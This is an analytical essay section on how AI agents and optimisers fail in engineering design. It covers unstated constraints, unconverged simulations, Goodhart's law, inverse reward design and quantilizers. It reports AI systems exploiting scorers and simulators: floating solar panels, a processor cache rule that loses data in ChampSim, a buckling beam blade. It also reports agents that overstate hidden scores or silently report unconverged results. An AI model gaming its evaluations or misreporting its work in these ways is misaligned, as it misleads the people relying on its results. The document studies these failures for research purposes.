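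The second model scored worse but has a sounder basis, and the two scores can't be used to rank the models because they come from different tests. Zhang and Yakobson do not report using either student to simulate switching. They judge the first model by the missing crossings, which are a good reason to distrust it but don't measure how badly it fails.

The study made both changes at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. The 20-picosecond sentence is enough to explain the crossings and the higher first error. The agent's published notes on the paper give the number of models, the thresholds for selecting snapshots and the size of the training set, but no simulation length, so the paper alone might not have fixed the main fault. The thresholds did help at 1,000 K. The agent followed the paper only in part, training two students although its notes recorded four models.

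Most of the missing knowledge that Zhang and Yakobson call tacit was easier to supply than that word suggests. The thresholds were in a published paper that the agent had not been given. The simulation length, which is undocumented knowledge in the sense used here, could be stated in a sentence. This helps explain why such a small intervention could work.

### A transition temperature without a convergence check

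The second task was to find the crystal's Curie temperature, above which a ferroelectric loses its built-in polarisation. The agent had to simulate a single layer at several temperatures and track an order parameter, a number that is large in the polarised state and falls towards zero as the order disappears. The agent used the average displacement of the copper atoms from the middle of the layer.

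Near the transition, the copper atoms switch back and forth, so a short simulation may sample an unrepresentative period. Researchers therefore check for convergence, meaning that the average would change little if the simulation ran longer. The agent did not make this check in its first run. It reported a Curie temperature of 230 ± 35 K, although its order parameter rose from 0.101 Å at 300 K to 0.153 Å at 350 K. The order should weaken as the crystal warms, so this increase of about 50% should have prompted the agent to recheck its data.

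The researchers then required the agent to run a pilot simulation near the expected transition and confirm that the order parameter had settled. In the pilot, the agent counted 46 sign reversals. Positive and negative values would have cancelled in a plain average, so the agent switched to averaging the magnitude. It finished in 8 steps instead of 17 and reported 261 ± 10 K.

The first range runs from 195 to 265 K and the second from 251 to 271 K. The second result is more precise and better supported, but because the ranges overlap, it does not show that the first was wrong. Both runs used 100 picoseconds near the transition, so longer simulations there do not explain the improvement. The first agent had also run a pilot of about 140 picoseconds at 325 K, which gave it data it could have used to question its result, but it had no instruction to do so.

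The experimental value for the bulk crystal is about 315 K, but the value for a single layer should differ. The researchers had the agent repeat the calculation for the bulk, and it obtained 343 ± 5 K, close to the 340 K already reported for the same force field. This supports the general procedure but does not independently check the single-layer figure.

Unconverged results that look complete also occur beyond this crystal. *Autonomous Quantum Simulation through Large Language Model Agents* (2026) reports code that ran without exceptions even though its numerical settings were too coarse to give a correct answer.

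Each version of the two MatClaw tasks ran only once, so some of the difference between runs may be chance. Park and colleagues repeated a comparable job, calculating how fast lithium ions diffuse, 30 times. Their system, Paimon, divides the work among several agents, has other models review it, and follows a procedure written by experts. Twenty-two runs had no errors, four had harmless ones, and four ended in silent errors. With so few runs, the true rate of silent errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 30%. A single agent with the same written procedure produced 12 silent errors, though the researchers had not optimized that setup.

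A written rule about convergence made the right behaviour possible but did not prevent one of Paimon's silent errors. The procedure required the system to extend a simulation if a certain fit was too poor. The system did so in three runs. In three others it reported the unconverged value with a warning, which the researchers counted as harmless, and in one it reported the value without a warning.

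### What engineering benchmarks add

EngDesign, introduced in *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025), was an early attempt to count such failures across engineering. It has 101 design tasks from nine fields and uses simulations and other programs to check the answers. The best model passed 34%. Missing domain knowledge and violated constraints together made up roughly 55 to 67% of the errors in the failures of three models, all since superseded.

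The violated constraints were written in the task descriptions, which reviewers had checked for completeness, so that figure doesn't measure unwritten knowledge. A smaller category, 10.5 to 18.8% of the errors, is closer to the guesses described here. In these cases, the model applied a textbook solution without adapting it. Feedback helped a good deal, and OpenAI's o3 approached a 60% pass rate after ten attempts on a subset of 71 tasks. But the feedback came from an evaluation program that already contained the requirements, and a real project may not have such a program.

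Later models do better on harder work but still break rules. *PLE* (Han, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) includes 85 professional tasks in electrical, civil, structural and mechanical engineering, with an average of 61 project files each. The best combination, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, scored 50.6%. On the tasks that engineers and AI agents had built together, its designs satisfied 91% of their constraints on average, but only 41.3% of the designs satisfied every constraint on safety and feasibility. A high average can hide many unacceptable designs, because one broken safety rule makes a design unacceptable. The rules were in the project files, so the result concerns finding and applying written requirements.

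*FDE-Gym* (2026) comes closer to measuring the effect of a missing rule, because it compares the same 20 tasks with and without their constraints. When the constraints were withheld, agents could still discover them by asking stakeholders. Withholding them lowered the scores of three leading models by 0.28 on average (95% interval 0.17 to 0.39). Making the request vague and then misleading as well lowered scores by only a further 0.04, which is within the uncertainty. Part of the 0.28 drop is a penalty for asking more questions, but the delivered systems also got worse.

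An agent can also think of the right constraint but misapply it. *MolDesignBench* (2026) tests agents on designing molecules for scenarios that imply limits on the molecules' properties. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, left out an implied limit in 74% of its failed designs. Across nearly all the agents, however, the most widespread failure was to acknowledge a limit but wrongly judge that the molecule satisfied it, so supplying the limit would not have fixed those designs.

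In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) found a problem similar to MatClaw's flawed test. They gave 14 models 26 long engineering tasks, including the design of concrete buildings and an electric aircraft. On most tasks, they scored the finished work both on cases the agent could test and on hidden ones that an engineer would expect from the description. Scores averaged 18 points lower on the hidden cases, and the agents overestimated their hidden scores by 21 points on average. The researchers chose tasks that leading models found hard, so the gap may be smaller on routine work.

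### Telling a guess from an exploit

MatClaw's first run met its stated criterion but missed the purpose, as an exploit does. The error was low because the simulations broke an unwritten constraint on their length, so the run even fits the wording of the earlier definition of an exploit. A workable way to tell a wrong guess from an exploit is to ask whether a search for a higher score selected the flaw.

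The agent in MatClaw appears to have guessed. It chose 1-picosecond simulations before it had any score to improve, and it did not try other lengths and keep the one with the lowest error. If it had started with 20 picoseconds, measured an error of 0.103, and shortened the simulations until the error fell below 0.10, the flaw would have been an exploit. Either process could have produced the same model, so an investigator needs the record of what the agent tried.

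The distinction matters because search multiplies flaws. Let p be the chance that a single attempt contains a particular flaw, and suppose that flawed attempts always score higher than sound ones. An agent that makes n independent attempts and keeps the best returns a flawed one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 10%, the chance is 10% for one attempt, 65% for ten and over 99% for fifty. If the agent picks one of the fifty without looking at the scores, the chance stays at 10%. An investigator can therefore compare how often the flaw appears among all attempts with how often it appears among those the agent kept.

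A result found by searching for a high score is not necessarily an exploit. In MatClaw's third task, the researchers gave the agent a numerical measure of whether copper atoms were switching one after another along a chain. The agent tried 14 combinations of temperature and electric field and found one that scored 0.32, just above the threshold of 0.3. It selected that result for its score, but a plot of the individual atoms also showed switching that spread along the chain, so there was no evident flaw behind the score.

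Some cases remain hard to classify. A stopping rule slightly favours easy tests, because a run with an easy test ends at once while a run with a proper test has to continue. Selection may also have happened before the run, if a developer rewarded the model during training for meeting stated targets quickly. That training could have favoured short simulations, and the record of a single run would not show it. There is no evidence that this happened with MatClaw. The gap that Cole and colleagues measured could also have both causes. Agents improve their designs against the cases they can see, which may select solutions that work only in those cases, and they may also never think of the other conditions.

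The optimiser that thinned the bracket to 2 mm produced an exploit without having any intentions. Cole and colleagues did consider intent in their scoring, giving zero to trials in which a model had intentionally cheated and the exploit reached the graded work. This changed the scores of eight of the 2,912 trials.

The criterion also affects how much a repair can fix. One sentence about simulation length removed MatClaw's bad guess. Adding the foundry's 4 mm limit would correct the bracket too, but the optimiser would keep removing material wherever the specification still allowed it.

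## How an optimiser exploits a constraint nobody wrote down

Exploits like the 2 mm bracket follow from how optimisation works. If obeying an unwritten constraint would worsen the score, any search method that is thorough enough will return a design that breaks it.

### The two-set argument

Let S be the set of designs that satisfy every stated constraint, and let T be the set of designs that also satisfy the unwritten ones. If the best design in S scores strictly better than every design in T, it must break an unwritten constraint.

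The proof is by contradiction. If the best design in S broke no unwritten constraint, it would belong to T, so it could not score strictly better than every design in T, which contradicts the assumption.

The words "strictly better" matter because some omissions are harmless. If the foundry could cast 1 mm walls, the 2 mm arm would already lie in T, and omitting the casting limit from the specification would do no harm. Engineers omit many such constraints without noticing. The dangerous omissions are constraints that conflict with the objective, as a minimum thickness conflicts with low mass.

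Any design in S that beats the best design in T is an exploit, even if it is not the best in S, so a search can return one long before it finishes. Adding one missing constraint shrinks S, but if the best design left in S still beats everything in T, it breaks a constraint that is still missing.

### A steel beam with a missing limit

Consider a solid steel bar that sticks out 1 m from a wall and carries a load F of 1,000 N at its free end. The specification asks for the least mass with a stress of at most 200 MPa, which is 200 N/mm². For a section of height h and thickness t, the stress formula used for the bracket becomes

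σ = 6FL / (th²).

At the stress limit, th² = 30,000 mm³. With a density of 7,850 kg/m³ and h in millimetres, the mass in kilograms is then

m = ρLth = 235.5 / h.

Every increase in height therefore makes the bar lighter, so the stated problem has no best design until something caps the height. If the cap is 300 mm, the optimum is a blade 300 mm tall and 0.33 mm thick, with a mass of about 0.8 kg.

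A strip that thin, standing on edge, bends sideways and twists long before the steel reaches its stress limit. Engineers call this lateral-torsional buckling. For a load at mid-height on the free end, the standard formula for the force that causes it is

F_cr = 4.013 √(EI · GJ) / L².

Here EI is the stiffness against sideways bending, with I = ht³/12, and GJ is the stiffness against twisting. For a thin strip, J is approximately ht³/3. Taking E as 200,000 N/mm² and Poisson's ratio as 0.3, which makes G about 76,900 N/mm², gives

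F_cr ≈ 0.083 ht³ newtons, with h and t in millimetres.

The blade buckles under a load of about 1 N. It would also buckle under its own weight of 7.7 N, because the buckling limit for a load spread along its length is about 3 N.

An engineer who sees this result might add a minimum thickness of 3 mm. The optimiser then returns a beam that looks much more sensible but buckles at less than a quarter of its load. To get a beam that carries its full load, the engineer has to add a limit on buckling itself.

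| Limits in the specification | Height × thickness | Mass | Buckles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress, and height up to 300 mm | 300 × 0.33 mm | 0.8 kg | 0.9 N |
| Also thickness of at least 3 mm | 100 × 3 mm | 2.4 kg | 224 N |
| Also buckling load of at least 1,000 N | 74 × 5.5 mm | 3.2 kg | about 1,000 N |

The 3 mm rule was a guess at the symptom, and it has no effect on the last design, which is already thicker than that. The 100 by 3 mm bar may be the most troublesome of the three designs, because somebody might order it, while nobody would build the blade.

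These figures rest on several simplifications. The thin-strip formula for J overstates the last beam's buckling load by about 2%. *Side busking of the cantilever beam with narrow rectangular cross section* (2019) relates the critical force to the point where the load acts, so hanging the weight elsewhere on the section would change that force. The mass and stress calculations also ignore the bar's own weight and any initial bend.

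The last beam has no safety factor, so it sits exactly at both limits and no engineer should build it. Requiring a buckling load of 2,000 N would give a section of about 65 by 7.2 mm and a mass of 3.6 kg. The 3.2 kg beam may also break other unwritten constraints. For example, its tip sags 9 mm under the load, and the specification sets no limit on sag.

### How search effort turns a rare flaw into a likely one

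The blade comes from an optimiser that always finds the best design. A weaker search might miss this blade, and its chance of doing so depends on how many designs it tries.

Suppose a program draws heights up to 300 mm and thicknesses up to 100 mm uniformly at random, and discards any bar that exceeds the stress limit. About 2.4% of the remaining bars buckle under the load. About 1% of the remaining bars are lighter than the best sound beam, and by the two-set argument all of these are exploits. If the program keeps the lightest bar it has seen, drawing one of these exploits is enough to displace every sound candidate.

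The earlier formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, applies here with p = 1%. The probability of finding an exploit is about 10% in ten tries, 50% in 69 and 87% in 200. An allowed bar picked without regard to mass has only a 2.4% chance of being one that buckles. The extra computing was meant to produce a better beam, but it has made failure almost certain.

The formula assumes independent random draws, which few serious optimisers use. A search that moves step by step towards lower mass would reach the blade sooner, because every increase in height along the stress limit reduces mass. But a search that starts from an ordinary beam and stops early may never reach an unsound design. The number of tries is therefore a rough guide to the risk, which also depends on where the search starts and which direction it takes.

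Exploits also occur in simulators and in code. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes of surprising AI behaviour, some of which involve unstated constraints.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart noticed a similar problem in monetary policy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes his 1975 remark that statistical patterns usually break down when people start using them for control. The better-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with this wording and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it.

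*Embedded Agency* uses David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's division of Goodhart's law into four mechanisms. In the regressional kind, the measure is imperfectly correlated with the goal, as when a coach picks basketball players by height alone. In the extremal kind, optimisation moves outside the range where the correlation held. In the causal kind, the measure and the goal share a cause, so raising one does not raise the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates this kind with a scoring model that rewards long answers because informative answers tend to be long. In the adversarial kind, the system being measured manipulates the measure.

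The beam is a clear extremal case. Ordinary steel bars that pass the stress check usually carry their load, which is why the check is useful. The optimiser's blade is outside that ordinary range, and the check is wrong for it by a factor of about 1,000. *Embedded Agency* points out that extremal cases are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because behaviour changes sharply as the search intensifies, with little warning from past results.

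How much harm the law does depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) writes the measure M as the goal G plus a discrepancy ξ:

M = G + ξ.

If the discrepancies follow a normal distribution, selecting for a high M causes only a very weak form of the problem. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, huge errors are rare but not negligible, and M and G are negatively correlated among the highest values of M. The top designs then rank highly mostly because of their errors. Testing a measure on typical cases cannot distinguish these situations, because typical cases contain few huge errors.

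### When an objective leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) examine which omissions from an objective are harmful, a question Goodhart's law leaves open. In their model, a human cares about L attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that includes only J of them. More of any attribute is better for the human, but all of them draw on limited resources, so the robot has to trade them against each other.

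Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute has fallen to its minimum. The proof resembles the two-set argument. If an unmentioned attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned one. That would improve the stated objective, so the state could not have been final.

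This need not be a disaster, because the minimum may be tolerable. The second theorem gives conditions under which it is a disaster. Loosely, it applies when changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and when at least one unmentioned attribute can fall low enough. The robot's work then eventually pushes the human's utility below any given level. In an illustration with four attributes of a content feed, including advertising revenue and community well-being, optimising any two of them eventually lowers the total value.

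The beam follows the same pattern. Suppose the firm already uses a bar 60 mm high and 8.3 mm thick, with a mass of 3.9 kg and a buckling load of about 2,900 N. Making the bar taller and thinner while keeping it at the stress limit improves the design until the height reaches 74 mm and the mass 3.2 kg. After that, the mass keeps falling but the beam no longer works. Each doubling of the height halves the mass and divides the buckling load by 32, so without a cap on height the buckling load, which no constraint mentions, would fall towards zero.

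A small error in the objective can keep an agent from pursuing the true goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the true goal has a large reward M, but reaching it commits the agent to a long period without reward. If the stated reward also gives M/20 for staying at a useful intermediate step, the agent gets more reward by staying there forever.

One of two remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to stop the robot from changing the attributes that the objective omits, which makes any gain in the stated objective a real gain. On the beam, this would prevent the blade, but it would also prevent any weight reduction, because no solid bar lighter than 3.9 kg meets the stress limit and keeps the 2,900 N buckling load. More seriously, somebody would have to tell the optimiser to preserve the buckling load, and the constraint is missing because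 nobody thought of it. The researchers acknowledge that protecting a large and unknown set of attributes is hard.

The other remedy is for the human to revise the objective at regular intervals, or switch the robot off. If the robot may do arbitrary damage between revisions, the best outcome the human can guarantee is zero gain, by switching it off at once. The human can guarantee a better outcome if the robot wastes no resources, changes the world slowly enough for the human to react, and always works on the attributes that matter most at the time.

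Suppose an engineer inspects the beam each time its height grows by 10%. The buckling load falls from 2,900 N to about 1,800, then 1,100, then 690. She has to stop the search between a section of 73 by 5.7 mm and one of 80 by 4.7 mm, and she can't tell by looking which one fails. Frequent review helps only if she checks for buckling, or checks so many properties that buckling is bound to be included. The model assumes that the human knows her own preferences at each step, but an engineer with tacit knowledge may recognise that a blade is a bad design and still not notice when a bar is.

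### Incomplete contracts and implied terms

Lawyers and economists have long dealt with instructions that leave things out. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare a reward function to a contract. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, because it doesn't say that the peas must not be rotten. People leave terms out because they cannot foresee everything, because drafting takes effort, or because nobody could check afterwards whether a term was met. Sometimes they expect to renegotiate once they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable.

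Yet incomplete contracts mostly work, because law and custom supply implied terms. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day a vase is in her path. The contract does not mention vases, but she walks around the vase because she knows that a court, her employer or her own conscience would treat breaking it as a breach. A robot rewarded by the same rule has no access to these implied terms, so it knocks the vase over.

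A contractor who received the beam specification would likewise understand that the beam has to hold the load. Today's language-model agents can recover the missing lateral buckling constraint because it is in textbooks, though they may still fail to apply it. The foundry's 4 mm casting limit, however, comes from local practice. A contractor would learn it by working with the foundry for a while, but an agent has no such history unless somebody supplies it.

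Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want machines that can find out what the surrounding norms require. They think writing a community's norms into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract. Whether it is acceptable to break the vase, for instance, depends on circumstances such as whether the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment. Their proposal is a research programme, with no working method yet.

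They also draw a more immediate lesson from the economics of tasks that are hard to measure. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued that it can be better to pay a teacher a fixed salary than to reward test scores, because strong rewards for measurable results pull effort away from work that can't be measured. For the beam, this would mean weakening the reward for low mass, say by giving no credit for going below 3.5 kg. That removes the incentive to go as far as the blade, but it does not favour a sound design. Under the random draws described earlier, fewer than 2% of the bars that satisfy the stress limit and weigh less than 3.5 kg are sound. A weaker incentive would help mainly if the search began from ordinary beams and stopped as soon as it reached the target.

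### Treating the stated objective as evidence

An optimiser normally treats its objective as the definition of what people want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead treats the objective as evidence of what they want. On this view, a designer writes an objective with certain situations in mind and checks that it produces good behaviour in those, so it provides little evidence of what she wants in situations she did not consider.

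They express this as a probability. Let w be a candidate for the true objective and w̃ the objective that the designer wrote. Let V(w, w̃) be how good, by the standard of w, the robot's behaviour would be in the designer's test cases if it followed w̃. Then

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β V(w, w̃)),

where β expresses how competent the designer is. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each candidate w, given the w̃ that she actually wrote. If two candidates would have led to the same behaviour in the test cases, what she wrote gives no reason to choose between them.

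The researchers tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass, and she tests it on maps of dirt and grass. The robot then has to cross maps that are 5% lava, which her objective does not mention. A robot that follows the objective literally may drive straight through the lava. The new method gives substantial probability to objectives that penalise lava, because these would have produced the same routes on the original maps. The robot plans for the worst plausible objective and goes around the lava.

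This worked reliably when the robot had a separate signal for each terrain. It still helped when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no signal for lava. It did worse when the terrain was first labelled by a classifier with categories only for dirt, grass and target, because the labels are a non-linear function of the sensor readings, which makes the designer's objective harder to infer.

To apply this to the beam, suppose the engineer had in mind the flat bars in the firm's store, all at least 6 mm thick. The lightest of these that meets the stress limit is about 71 by 6 mm, and it does not buckle. "Least mass within the stress limit" and "least mass within the stress limit, without buckling" therefore select the same bar, so her instruction is no evidence that she would accept a beam that buckles. An optimiser using the method would consider both objectives, find that they score the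 blade very differently, and stay with the 3.3 kg bar.

It can do this only if the candidate objectives include one that penalises the blade. The optimiser needs some feature, such as thickness, that distinguishes the blade from the bars in the store, but it does not need the concept of buckling, just as the robot did not need a signal for lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state this limit, and they also assume simple linear objectives and designers whose errors are not systematic. Tacit knowledge violates the assumption about errors, because experts tend to leave out the same things every time, the ones everyone around them takes for granted.

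This caution can also rule out good designs. The researchers note that a robot which avoids unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. For the beam, one such good design is a rectangular steel tube 70 mm high and 35 mm wide, with walls 1.5 mm thick. It carries the load at 176 MPa, is in no danger of buckling sideways, and has a mass of only 2.4 kg. An optimiser that rejects everything unlike the bars in the store would reject the tube along with the blade, and so would the 3 mm minimum thickness. The researchers also suggest a better use of the method, which is to turn the disagreement into a question the designer can answer, such as "Would a section under 6 mm thick be acceptable?"

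### Quantilizers

Another approach is to limit how hard the optimiser pursues its objective, on the assumption that the objective is wrong somewhere. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed such an agent, called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the need with an agent that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the proposal, together with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper, among works on limiting optimisation power.

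A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions that people usually take. It ranks them by the stated objective and picks one at random from the top fraction q. This makes any single action at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If a fraction p of the base actions contain a hidden flaw, the quantilizer therefore picks a flawed one with probability at most

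p / q.

Suppose that one in 1,000 of the firm's past designs for similar loads would buckle. Picking at random from the lightest 10% gives at most a 1% chance of a beam that buckles. The bound rises to 10% for the lightest 1%, and to 100% for the lightest 0.1%, where it guarantees nothing. The choice of q explicitly limits how much optimisation can raise the risk, which the other proposals do not do, and the engineer does not have to know what the flaw is.

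The result depends on the base distribution. If the base is the random bars described earlier, more than 99.9% of the lightest 1% buckle, so a quantilizer that picks from them almost always returns an exploit. The firm's own designs are a better base because the people who made them applied the unwritten rules without having to state them. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* defends the assumption by arguing that a teacher may forget to mention some failures but should not leave out mistakes he often makes.

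That makes quantilizers unusually well suited to tacit knowledge, at least where a firm has kept good records of similar work. They are less useful for a new product, which has no past designs to draw on. A quantilizer also cannot return a design that nobody in its base would have produced, so the firm would get the 2.4 kg tube only if one of its engineers had already thought of using tubes.

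## Designs that succeed in simulation and fail in the physical world

An optimiser searches for designs using scores calculated from a simulation, and almost never tests a physical object such as a beam under load. The result therefore depends on simulator fidelity, which is how closely the simulation reproduces the physical behaviour that matters for the design. If the simulator predicts better performance for some designs than they would really have, the search can raise its score by moving towards them.

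### What a simulator leaves out

Simulators leave out most of a product's life, because every added effect takes computing time and somebody has to supply data for it. The stress formula for the cast bracket covers only a load and a piece of metal. It treats the wall end of the arm as perfectly fixed, so the result is the same for a bracket bolted to concrete and one screwed to plasterboard. It has no term for the casting process, for years of vibration and corrosion, or for the space a fitter needs to turn a spanner. Engineers who read the result take these things into account themselves, often without noticing.

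Simulators also use numerical approximations. A program cannot calculate the stress at every point of a part, so it divides the part into a mesh of small elements and calculates values for each. It also advances time in steps and treats very small distances as zero. These approximations do little harm on ordinary designs, but a search may find shapes for which the error is large and improves the score.

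*AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (Starostina, Hermann and colleagues, 2026) reports such an error in Tosca, an industrial program that reshapes parts to lower their stress. One of Tosca's included examples is a plate with a hole, modeled with 16 elements along a quarter of the hole's edge. On that mesh, Tosca's best shape after 15 simulations had a peak stress of 95.5 MPa. On a mesh with 96 elements along the same edge, the same shape reached 109.4 MPa, because it contained a sharp step that the coarse mesh could not resolve. The coarse mesh therefore understated the peak stress by 13%, though the new shape was still a real improvement on the round hole, which reached 171.6 MPa on the fine mesh.

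Physics engines for games and robots have similar gaps. Dharna and colleagues describe simulated hide-and-seek players that pushed a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, so that it passed through the wall and their opponents could no longer use it. Their collection is a sequel to one on evolutionary algorithms that Joel Lehman and colleagues published in 2020, which includes a six-legged robot that flipped onto its back to move quickly without its feet touching the ground. Scientists supplied 16 of the 26 accounts in the newer collection first-hand. These are good evidence of what happened, but accounts chosen for being surprising can't show how common such behaviour is.

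### The solar panels that floated

In one project at Google Research, a search exploited both missing physics and a numerical shortcut. *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, 2026) describes the project, which aimed to improve solar structures for flat roofs. A flat panel wastes much of the morning and evening sun. In Boston at 7 a.m. on the summer solstice, the sun is about 20° above the horizon, so a horizontal panel receives only cos 70°, or about a third, of the light that a panel facing the sun would receive. In 2012, Bernardi and colleagues showed through calculations and experiments that panels arranged in three dimensions can collect several times as much energy from the same roof area. One of their designs was an open cube with solar cells on the floor and the four walls.

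The researchers first had a coding agent, Google's Antigravity, reproduce the 2012 results with the original software. A language model then searched for better structures. It read a program that generated a structure, along with the structure's score, and wrote a modified program. The attempts formed a branching tree. The score was the energy the structure would collect on 21 June. The simulator calculated this by dividing the panels into small patches. For every six minutes of daylight, it traced a ray from each patch towards the sun and counted the patch as shaded if the ray hit another panel.

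The first runs found structures about four times as efficient as a flat plate. Some of the panels floated about 10 m above the roof with no supports. Light passed underneath them to places that a supporting wall would have shaded. The simulator calculated only light, so it did not penalize designs that lacked supports.

Antigravity identified the flaw and proposed a connectivity check for the scoring program. The check first marks every triangular panel that stands on the ground, then repeatedly marks any panel that shares a corner with a marked one until no more can be added. If any panel remains unmarked, the program treats part of the structure as floating and applies a heavy penalty. The check doesn't test strength, so a heavy roof that meets a wall at a single corner would pass. It would also wrongly penalize a panel resting safely on the middle of another panel's edge, because the two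 share no corner.

With the check in place, the search again returned high scores, this time from stacks of overlapping panels and slivers less than a millimetre across. The gaps between them were so small that simulated rays passed through some panels without casting a shadow on the next, so several panels collected the same sunlight. The search also placed panels outside the permitted space, where they escaped the shadows. The researchers added penalties for overlaps and enforced the boundary.

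After each search, Antigravity and the human expert directing the work examined the best structures and separated real improvements from designs that broke the laws of physics. Antigravity then changed the simulator or the scoring program, and the search began again. Brenner and colleagues do not separate the expert's contribution from the agent's, so the study provides no evidence that an agent could have supervised the search alone. A language model had also written the floating designs. Such a model can easily explain that a panel needs support, but applying that knowledge did not raise the score during the search, while floating panels did.

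An energy balance could have exposed the problem before anyone looked at a structure. Imagine a box of side s around the structure, as tall as it is wide. Let θ be the sun's angle from the vertical and φ the angle between its compass direction and one pair of walls. The sunlight entering the box is then

P = I s² [cos θ + sin θ (|sin φ| + |cos φ|)],

where I is the intensity of direct sunlight. The first term is the light through the top, and the rest comes through the two sunlit walls. Adding this up over the day, with the study's own formula for I, gives about 2.6 times what the flat plate collects. No structure in the box can do better, even if it absorbs every ray. A score of four would need a box about twice as tall as it is wide. Floating panels do not let more light into the box, so they probably cannot account for the whole score. Panels outside the box, or light counted twice, could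 explain the rest.

After the repairs, the scores were much lower.

| Structure | Panel area relative to roof area | Energy relative to flat plate |
|---|---|---|
| Flat plate | 1 | 1.00 |
| "High Table": east and west walls with a roof | 3 | 1.99 |
| Open cube, from 2012 | 5 | 2.24 |
| Cavity open to the south, with a dividing wall | 5 | 2.30 |
| "Tilted waffle" of 50 panels | Up to 20 | 2.29 |

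The best new design collects 2.9% more energy than the open cube with the same panel area. The cube already collects about 86% of what the energy balance allows, so no design of the same outer size could beat it by more than about 16%. The High Table may be the more useful result, because it collects 89% as much energy as the cube with 40% less panel area.

It is unclear whether the 2.9% would hold on a real roof, because Brenner and colleagues give no error estimate for the simulator and report no physical test. The simulator also leaves out wind, diffuse light and electrical losses between mismatched panels. Brenner and colleagues chose a single day for illustration, and the search adapted to it. The waffle's tilted walls lean by 19°, which matches the noon sun's angle from the vertical in Boston on the summer solstice. In late December, that angle is about 66°. An owner who wants power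 all year also needs the design to perform well on the other 364 days, but the search was not given that constraint.

### Processor designs and a simulator built for people

A floating panel is obvious in a picture, but a similar flaw in a processor design may be buried in hundreds of lines of code. *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to design rules for what a processor's cache should discard when it is full. The cache is a small, fast memory for data that the processor is likely to need again. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program and build on the versions that score well. Here, the score was the number of instructions that a simulated processor completed per clock cycle in ChampSim, a popular simulator.

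The search found what the researchers call a "simulator escape". When a rule made written data bypass the cache, the ChampSim simulator lost the data. A real processor has to store that data somewhere, which takes time. Skipping this work made the simulated processor look faster, but a real chip that lost data this way would be useless.

Legitimate improvements in this field are small. New designs have typically beaten earlier winners by 1% to 3%, and ArchAgent's design gained 0.9% on a standard set of programs. A design that gained a few percent by exploiting a loophole would therefore outscore almost any legitimate one.

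Gupta and colleagues' prompt told the models to write only what hardware could implement and to use at most 48 KB of extra storage. The models occasionally failed to follow these instructions, so people checked the final candidates by hand. The follow-up, *ArchAgent v2* (Gonzalez, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), moved the storage limits into the scoring program. ChampSim cannot measure hardware cost, so every design had to include a function that reported the design's size, and the program rejected any design over the limit. A weakness of this method is that the same model wrote both the design and the function that measured it. The researchers used other language models to check that the two matched, and then checked the final design by hand. That design beat the winning human design from a recent competition by 0.3%.

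A storage limit covers only part of what makes a chip practical. *CHIA* (2026), which describes a framework for automated hardware research, notes that ChampSim gives no reliable feedback on power, area or critical paths (the slowest chains of logic, which limit the clock speed). *System Evaluation and Red-Teaming* (2026), a chapter of a Harvard textbook in progress, warns that a candidate can pass a fast simulator and then fail in the more detailed tools engineers use to design chips.

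*Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) treats this problem as less serious. It proposes five levels of evaluation with increasing fidelity, and argues that the highest, which includes hardware prototypes, is often unnecessary. It says the field accepts cycle-by-cycle simulation as sufficient for established kinds of digital logic. But that acceptance came from experience with human designs. Gupta and colleagues note that only people acting in good faith used these simulators in the past. A person who noticed that data was vanishing would have reported a bug. A simulator's good record on human designs is therefore weak evidence about designs that a search has selected for their scores.

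### A stent redesigned within written limits

Starostina and colleagues achieved a much larger improvement on a mechanical part, with no sign of an exploit in the final design. They asked GPT-6 Astra to redesign a stent, a small metal scaffold that holds a narrowed blood vessel open. Doctors crimp the stent onto a balloon, move it to the narrowing, and inflate the balloon to expand it. This stent was made of magnesium, which dissolves in the body over time but tolerates less deformation than the metals in permanent stents. During expansion, the strain concentrates in the crowns, the bends of the stent's zigzag rings.

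The agent could set about 1,650 values in the CAD model and had 15 simulations of about two hours each, including one of the original design. The score was the 90th percentile of the strains in the 60 crowns, a level that only the six most strained crowns exceeded. The agent lowered the score by 32%, from 0.1604 to 0.1085, for $19 in model use. Rebuilding a design with a new mesh changed its score by at most 0.003, so the gain is far larger than the numerical noise.

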